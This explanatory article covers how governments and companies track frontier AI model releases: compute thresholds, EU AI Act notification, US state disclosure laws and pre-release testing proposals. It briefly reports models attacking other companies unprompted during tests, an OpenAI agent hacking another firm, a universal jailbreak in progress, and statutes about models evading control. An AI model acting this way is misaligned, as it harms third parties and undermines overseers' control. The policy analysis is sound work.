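# Frontier model release monitoring: how governments and companies track the most capable AI models

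## What a frontier model release is and who tracks it

Frontier model release monitoring means finding out, from outside the company that built it, when a new top-capability AI model exists, how capable it is and who can use it. Governments do this through laws, voluntary agreements and their own testing institutes. Research groups run public tests, journalists report on new models, and rival companies watch because a competitor's new model affects their business. Nearly all of the formal arrangements date from 2023 or later, and most depend at some point on information that only the developer has.

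A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. General-purpose means that one model can write text, program a computer and answer questions about science, whereas older AI systems usually did a single job. A model stops being a frontier model once better ones overtake it. This makes the definition awkward for legislators, who need to know which models a duty applies to, so each law sets its own test.

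### Weights, compute, benchmarks and system cards

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights determine the output the model produces for a given input. Developers set them by training. In pre-training, they feed the network huge amounts of text, images and audio while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers.

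Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. (People also use "compute" to mean the chips themselves, whose speed is measured in FLOP per second.) The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the expert assessment. A data centre with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations a second would need a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to do that many at full speed. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of that speed.

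Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training ends and before anyone has tested the model. But it has become a less reliable guide to capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since January 2025 more of the improvement has come from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger.

A benchmark measures capability directly by giving different models the same set of tasks and scoring them by the same rule. One well-known example, GPQA, consists of graduate-level science questions. But benchmark results from before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in real work, a problem described in the assessment as an "evaluation gap".

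Developers usually publish their own results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic, runs to 319 pages and covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, the models' tendency to misbehave and many benchmarks. Anthropic revised it twice in the first 16 days, once because the company had changed how a safeguard behaved and the release-day description of it was out of date.

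Outsiders can do more with a model when they have its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or its partners' servers and sells access through an app or an interface for programmers. It can add safeguards later, ban a customer or switch the model off. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Nobody can recall the weights after that, and users can remove the model's safeguards more easily.

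### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes deployment, which can be internal or external, from release, which means giving others access to the model. A company can therefore use a model internally every day without having released it. The table lists the stages and shows which outsiders can normally first see a model at each one.

| Stage | What the developer does | Who outside can first see the model |
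|---|---|---|
| Training | Sets the weights, saving intermediate versions ("snapshots") along the way | Regulators whose rules count training compute |
| Internal deployment | Lets its own staff use the model, for example to write code or do research | Embedded evaluators (outside assessors with standing access to the company), where the company has agreed to them |
| Limited access | Gives the model to selected organisations | Government institutes and other testers, often shortly before this stage; then the selected organisations |
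| General release | Offers the model to any customer | Public benchmark trackers, rivals, ordinary users, and regulators whose disclosure rules apply on release |
| Release of weights | Publishes the weights for download | Anyone, including people who want to modify the model |
| Later updates | Retrains the model or changes its safeguards | Users and testers who check again |

Few models pass through all six stages. A closed model never reaches the release of weights, and the developer of an open-weight model may skip limited access. The stages also overlap, because developers keep training a model while their staff use earlier snapshots of it. Developers may also test these snapshots instead of the final model. In some of the biological and chemical tests for Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot that lacked the usual refusals. It did not compare the two directly, but expected the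 final model to have broadly similar abilities.

A regulator that tracks training compute can, in principle, learn of a model first, because a training run can cross a threshold months before anyone uses the finished model, but the regulator still needs the developer to report the figure. Government testers see a model later but learn more about it because they can run it. In the United States, their access depends on developers' cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the current federal scheme, Executive Order 14409, as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. Public benchmark trackers mostly have to wait for general release. Journalists can learn of a model at any stage, and in the best-documented recent case they found out before the announcement.

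### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Outsiders know that internal use began on 24 February because Anthropic gave the date in the model's *System Card* (2026). Early signs in training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a model back from its internal coding tools for a 24-hour review. A small group ran about a dozen quick assessments, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and recommended going ahead. Anthropic had released its previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.6, in February as well.

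The public learned of the model 30 days later, by accident. On 26 March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable store (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). One was a draft announcement of a model named Claude Mythos, which said that the company had finished training the model and considered it far ahead of any other in hacking ability. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing software, confirmed that the model existed, and told Fortune that early-access customers were already trying it.

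Anthropic formally announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after it began using it internally. It published the system card but did not put the model on general sale, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Instead, Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software before attackers get similar tools. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

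Anthropic states in a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card that its decision against general release did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for severe risks. Mythos Preview was also the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. Both facts suggest that the case may not be typical. A company that judged the same risks differently could have released the model, and a more secretive one might have published much less.

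Anthropic then widened access. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations would join the original 50 or so. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was selling a public version less than three months after finding that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

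Fable 5 belongs to the same class as Mythos Preview, but it is a new model, so the February date does not apply to it. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners, but different safeguards. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, among other things. When a classifier triggers in the consumer apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic put the share of affected sessions at under 5 percent.

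This arrangement can mislead outside testers. In its card for the new models, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing exploits, while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because of the classifiers. A researcher who bought access to Fable 5 and ran a hacking benchmark would measure the product correctly but badly underestimate the underlying model.

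After general release, Anthropic suspended access to both versions on 12 June following a US export-control directive and later restored it, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind. When Anthropic then released an update, Claude Fable 5.1 and its counterpart Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

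Counting from 24 February, the public waited 30 days to learn that Mythos Preview existed, 42 days for its system card and 105 days for a model of its class that anyone could use. These are minimum gaps between a capability existing and the public knowing about it, because the model already worked in some form before staff received it.

### What a monitor needs to know, and what for

Monitors try to establish five facts about a model:

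- that it exists
- who made it
- when it reached each stage
- how capable it is
- who has access to it

For Mythos Preview, the first two came from a leak. The developer provided the internal date and the detailed capability results six weeks after the event, and only part of the list of users was public.

The maker of a closed model is usually easy to identify, but distillation complicates this. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student can gain much of the teacher's ability at a small fraction of the cost. Anthropic reports that it has identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and it built one of Fable 5's classifiers to detect them. If such an attempt succeeds, a monitor who knows who made the new model still knows only part of where its capability came from.

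How much each fact matters depends on the purpose. For security, officials and defenders want to know which dangerous abilities exist and who can use them, early enough to prepare. Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders that time. Its partners had nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Access matters a lot for security, so an open-weight model somewhat behind the frontier can be a bigger problem than a better model that fifty vetted organisations are using.

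Regulators must decide which models a law covers, which company has duties under it, and when those duties begin, so they want a test that developers cannot easily dispute. A training-compute threshold serves this purpose fairly well, even though it measures capability poorly.

The third purpose is pacing, an agreement among companies or states to slow the growth of frontier capability. Anyone checking such an agreement would care most about the best model each party has, released or not, so release dates help least for this purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and test most advanced models. They know least about systems used only inside the companies.

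### The first reporting rule and the testing institutes

The United States once had a rule that applied to AI models from the training stage. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, powerful general-purpose models (Federal Register, 2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to disclose current and planned training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Until the department wrote its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing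 clusters also had to report their location and total computing power.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). If the largest training runs did pass 10^26 FLOP in 2025, the revocation removed the threshold at about the time it would have begun to cover finished models regularly.

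The testing institutes have lasted longer, under new names. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI, and the American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that cites a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Testing continued after the name changes. AISI examined Fable 5 before its release, and Anthropic acknowledged that in a short initial test the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak,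 a general method for getting past the model's safeguards.

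## Compute thresholds and the European Union's duty to notify

The European Union has the closest remaining equivalent to the American reporting rule that President Trump revoked. Its AI Act gives developers at most two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of a model that has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission can learn of a model before training starts, when there is nothing yet to test.

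That timing is the main reason laws use compute as a trigger. Regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after training or even deployment, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. Compute also has practical advantages. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, and the companies that run data centres may be able to check a developer's figure.

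### Estimating training compute

For most language models, the estimate takes one line of arithmetic:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses on each piece of text), and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments into which developers split their data). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network does about two to produce its output, a multiplication and an addition, and the training algorithm needs about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

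Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 used in US state laws.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They also let a provider (the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name) estimate training compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved. Using the guidelines' figures for an H100 chip, a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50 percent utilisation, training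 the model above would take 20,000 chips about six weeks.

Estimates may be wrong by up to 30 percent. A provider that honestly expected to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have no duty to notify yet, although the true figure could be 1.17 × 10^25. The total also depends on what the provider adds up:

| Providers should count | Providers need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Testing and red-teaming |
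| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | Training a larger model from which they distill the new one |
| As a general rule, any other computation that adds to the model's capabilities | Training reward models, and experiments that only teach the staff something |

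### Notification, challenge and designation

A general-purpose model belongs to the Act's systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, as of 27 July 2026 the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, without requiring tests to demonstrate them.

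The provider must then notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two weeks run from when the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. Under the guidelines, providers are to make their estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks start then. If it doesn't, they have to keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in use.

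The notification can be very short. Under the guidelines, the provider reports the model's training compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the number. It does not have to give a release date or, unless it contests the classification, any test results. So the Commission learns early that a large model is coming, but not how capable it will be or when it will be released.

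The duty to notify may not apply to some models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The guidelines do treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example if the model is essential to a service the company sells. But a model that a company used only to speed up its own research could still be exempt.

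The Commission also counts models differently from the way companies name them. The guidelines treat a large pre-training run and all later development by the same provider as one model. On that reading, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share their weights, are one model. A company could release several much improved versions from one pre-training run after a single notification, so even a complete register would omit some important releases.

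A provider can argue in its notification that its model does not belong in the class. The provider carries the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a well-guarded model still poses the risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

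The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP, in this way. One objection is that designation covers only general-purpose models, and the guidelines exclude models that are competent at a narrow set of tasks. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

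If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company, but it first has to find out that the model exists.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. For outsiders, this list would be the most useful product of the procedure. The number of models notified or listed so far does not appear to be public, since neither the Commission's guidance nor press coverage of the first enforcement steps gives one. The best available indication is in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), which reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

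### The Code of Practice and the model report

Notification gives the Commission little information about risk. Most of that information comes later, through a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission says that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use the code to show they comply with the Act.

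For companies that sign the Code, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, mainly checks whether they follow it. Other providers have to explain how their own measures meet the law, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

The Code had 29 signatories in February 2026, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), though Meta still has to obey the Act.

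The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to systemic-risk models. Its main reporting duty is the Safety and Security Model Report, in which the company describes the model and how it should behave, explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and documents its risk assessment, tests and safeguards. The company also attaches any reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the EU market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and take up to 15 more working days to submit the full report.

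The AI Office gets a compute figure around the start of training and a detailed account at about the time of release, which can be many months later. The guidelines encourage "close informal cooperation" during training, but a company that says little in that period misses no deadline. This is a serious security gap, because an account that arrives on release day gives defenders no time to prepare.

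### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

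The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change the notification rules. The Commission's online text marks every passage that the omnibus changed, and Articles 51 and 52 have no marks. The omnibus mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate part of the Act, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Those rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

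The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to some of the most advanced developers and covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

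The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its information requests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Both had admitted that during test runs their models attacked other companies without being told to. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was still reviewing replies in October, including some from Chinese companies, and the requests did not in themselves mean that anyone had broken the law.

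None of this shows that the notification duty works. The known requests concern safety practices and training data, and there is no public sign that the Commission has found an unreported model. The Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be its best chance of learning about one. It has few people to follow up, with only 36 staff in its evaluation unit when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

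### Where compute fails as a proxy

Distillation is the clearest problem, because the guidelines exempt the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a company distills the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from the earlier example into one with 30 billion active parameters. Training the smaller model on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the larger model generates one trillion of those tokens, that adds about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, since generating text takes only two operations per parameter for each token. The total is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold. The smaller model may have much of the larger one's ability, but the company has no duty to notify unless the Commission designates the model.

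Better algorithms cause the same problem more slowly. If they halved the compute needed for a given level of capability each year (a rate assumed for simplicity), a developer could match that 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP after two years and stay below the threshold. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, so the EU's threshold now covers models that are far from the most advanced.

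Another difficulty is that a provider may not know in advance how much reinforcement learning it will do. In this kind of post-training, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training algorithm rewards the good ones. The compute used counts towards the EU total, but a calculation based only on pre-training data leaves it out. A model that used 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training would exceed the EU threshold if post-training added another 30 percent. The provider would then have to notify the European Commission, perhaps long after the model's first release.

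Inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, does not count toward the threshold, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing legal thresholds do not address it. A company can get better results from the same weights by letting the model work on a problem for longer, without increasing its training compute. More of the recent progress has come from inference-time compute, so the threshold fails to capture a growing share of capability gains.

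Outside companies that modify a model rarely trigger the duty to notify either. They normally become its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that means 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for a new systemic-risk model. If they cannot determine or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach these levels. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less compute, but can make the model more dangerous.

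The measures described so far depend on companies reporting honestly. A government could check for itself by monitoring large clusters of chips, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this works only while training dangerous models requires such clusters. If developers learned to spread a training run over many small sites, governments would have to limit the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, or ask intelligence agencies to look for hidden runs.

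### Raising, supplementing or keeping the threshold

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code, also supports revising it. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April it had still not committed to a change.

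Raising the threshold to 10^26 would match the American states and spare a small evaluation unit a lot of paperwork. It would also make the distillation problem worse, because the teacher model in the example would fall below the threshold along with its student. Models between the current and new thresholds would be covered only if the Commission noticed and designated them.

The evidence on how much regulation burdens companies is mixed. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11 percent of them later in the EU than in the United States, or withheld them from the EU. Regulation, largely data protection law, seemed to be the main cause of most delays, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. The data end before the Commission could impose fines,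 so they don't show how enforcement will affect releases.

Other proposals would add measures of capability or actual harm. The Act already allows this, since the Commission can supplement the threshold with benchmarks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes thresholds based on risk evaluations and observed impact as promising but hard to put into practice. It concludes that compute, if legislators use it at all, may work best as an easy first filter for deciding which companies deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* likewise keeps compute as a pre-screen and calls for other rules to cover what happens after training.

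The most convincing position is that compute thresholds should serve as an initial filter. They are a poor basis for deciding how strictly to treat a particular model, because they catch too many ordinary models and miss some dangerous ones. But a false alarm at the filtering stage creates little work, because the notification consists of a number and an explanation, and only a few companies can afford frontier training runs. Replacing compute with benchmarks would remove the early warning, because a developer cannot run a benchmark on a model before training it.

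## State disclosure laws and proposals for mandatory testing in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. All three set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, but a company that crosses it does not have to report the training run to anyone. The company's main duty begins when it makes the model available to outsiders, and it publishes most of its disclosures on its own website. The EU instead requires companies to disclose directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

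None of the three laws lets an official stop a release because the model is dangerous. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, members of Congress and a think tank proposed federal schemes that would go further, usually by having models tested before public release. They disagree about who should run the test and whether a bad result should block the release.

### Reports on release

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes count towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the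 previous calendar year.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat these definitions almost word for word. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini.

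Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing all this is enough, so a company that already publishes one with each release has little to change. But publishing this information is now mandatory, and a materially false statement about catastrophic risk is now illegal unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

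On paper, the states also track updates better than the EU does. The European Commission counts all versions from one pre-training run as a single model, while the state laws require a new report for each substantially modified version. But each large developer defines what counts as a substantial change in the safety framework it writes and publishes.

The laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. They exclude access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a limited group of customers access for their own work therefore seems to count as deployment. Early-access customers were trying Mythos Preview by 26 March, twelve days before Anthropic published its system card. Assuming the model passed the compute threshold, a report was due in March only if those customers were mainly using it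 for their own work rather than evaluating it. The laws give no rule for classifying a customer trial, so a company could keep a model out of public view for some weeks by calling early use an evaluation.

### Internal use and incidents

SB 53 also covers models that a company has not released. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from its own use of a frontier model. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and gives the office in writing. The company's published framework must also describe how it manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and how it reviews them before using a model "extensively internally".

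A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct amounting to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
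- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The statute sets no minimum content for the summary, so a company need not name the model, say when staff began using it, or give test scores. With summaries on a three-month schedule, the state could also have learned of Anthropic's Mythos Preview after the public did, because the company announced the model 42 days after internal use began.

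Outsiders will not see the summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law and limits access to officials with a specific need. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal-use assessments. Lawmakers removed that requirement and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. New York and Illinois have copied the requirement for confidential summaries, but companies there need the state's agreement to file on any schedule other than every three months. New York's office may also share the summaries with other government bodies, while California's information-sharing clause mentions only incident reports and reports from employees.

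The duty to report incidents is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

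In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had gone rogue during a security test and hacked into another company, according to a Reuters interview published in The Straits Times as *'I'm not a doomer'*. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the statute describes. Legislators who wanted such near misses reported would have to widen the statute's definition of a reportable incident.

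| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
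| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having good reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours from having good reason to believe one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| State register of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
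| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First public report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The registers will list companies rather than models. Monitors will be able to see which firms have identified themselves as large frontier developers, and the state will receive the names of anyone who owns 5 percent or more of those that are privately held.

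Illinois's audit requirement is the most useful addition. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, see unredacted documents, and report on whether the company has followed the law and its own framework. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. However, the auditor can find that a company fully complied with a weak framework, and the law does not require the auditor to test the model.

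A fine of one million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover. The fines also apply only to large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the section on civil penalties does not mention these companies.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge California's first year because the filings are confidential. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised reports on incidents, and the Attorney General must report on whistleblower complaints. Enforcement should be easier to see, since the Attorney General can recover a fine only by suing. The New York and Illinois duties have not yet begun.

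### Four designs for testing before release

Anthropic supported all three state laws, but in June 2026 it argued that disclosure was no longer enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models and pay at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review. The government could block or deter deployment if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with fines tied to global revenue.

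*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for mandatory testing by comparing AI with aviation. Aircraft are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed, so the Federal Aviation Administration requires technical testing before they fly. Amodei wants frontier models tested in the same way for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. Under his proposal, a government agency could do the testing, or private organisations could do it under government inspection. If a model failed, officials could block or reverse its release.

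Amodei says Anthropic did not ask for this earlier because, in 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He argues that premature rules could have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He thinks Mythos Preview settled the question for hacking. This is a good argument for testing hacking ability, but a much weaker one for testing for loss of control and automated research, where the tests are still immature.

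OpenAI published its own blueprint on 2 June, eight days before Anthropic's. Khan (2026) reviews OpenAI's blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. Under the blueprint, CAISI, the federal testing institute, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. Even without a veto, mandatory testing would be much better for monitoring than the state laws, because the government would learn of each covered model before the public could use it.

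In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Both rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that the government licenses and AI companies pay. *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, explains that under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order, even during development. But neither bill requires anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released.

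Sexton's own proposal would close that gap by having either CAISI or the IVOs review every frontier model before release. A model that failed could not go on sale. Any block would be temporary and reversible where possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first.

| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers the test | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company, plus an independent evaluator (public or private) | More than 10^25 FLOP at a company above the revenue or spending limit | The government, for four named risks |
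| OpenAI | CAISI | A planned frontier release; the blueprint leaves the threshold undefined | Nobody, on the basis of the CAISI test |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors | Continuing oversight, with no compulsory verdict before release | The Secretary of Commerce, after an auditor's warning |
| Third Way | CAISI or licensed private auditors | A planned US release of a model above a training and capability threshold | The reviewing body, or the government acting on its findings |

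A fifth idea, behind the AI Kill Switch Act, is to give federal officials a way to stop a model. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* lists a federal "kill switch" among the bills before Congress, alongside audits, transparency rules and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. Officials would still need some way to learn that a model was dangerous, so the switch complements a testing scheme but can't replace one.

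### The case against licensing, and the replies

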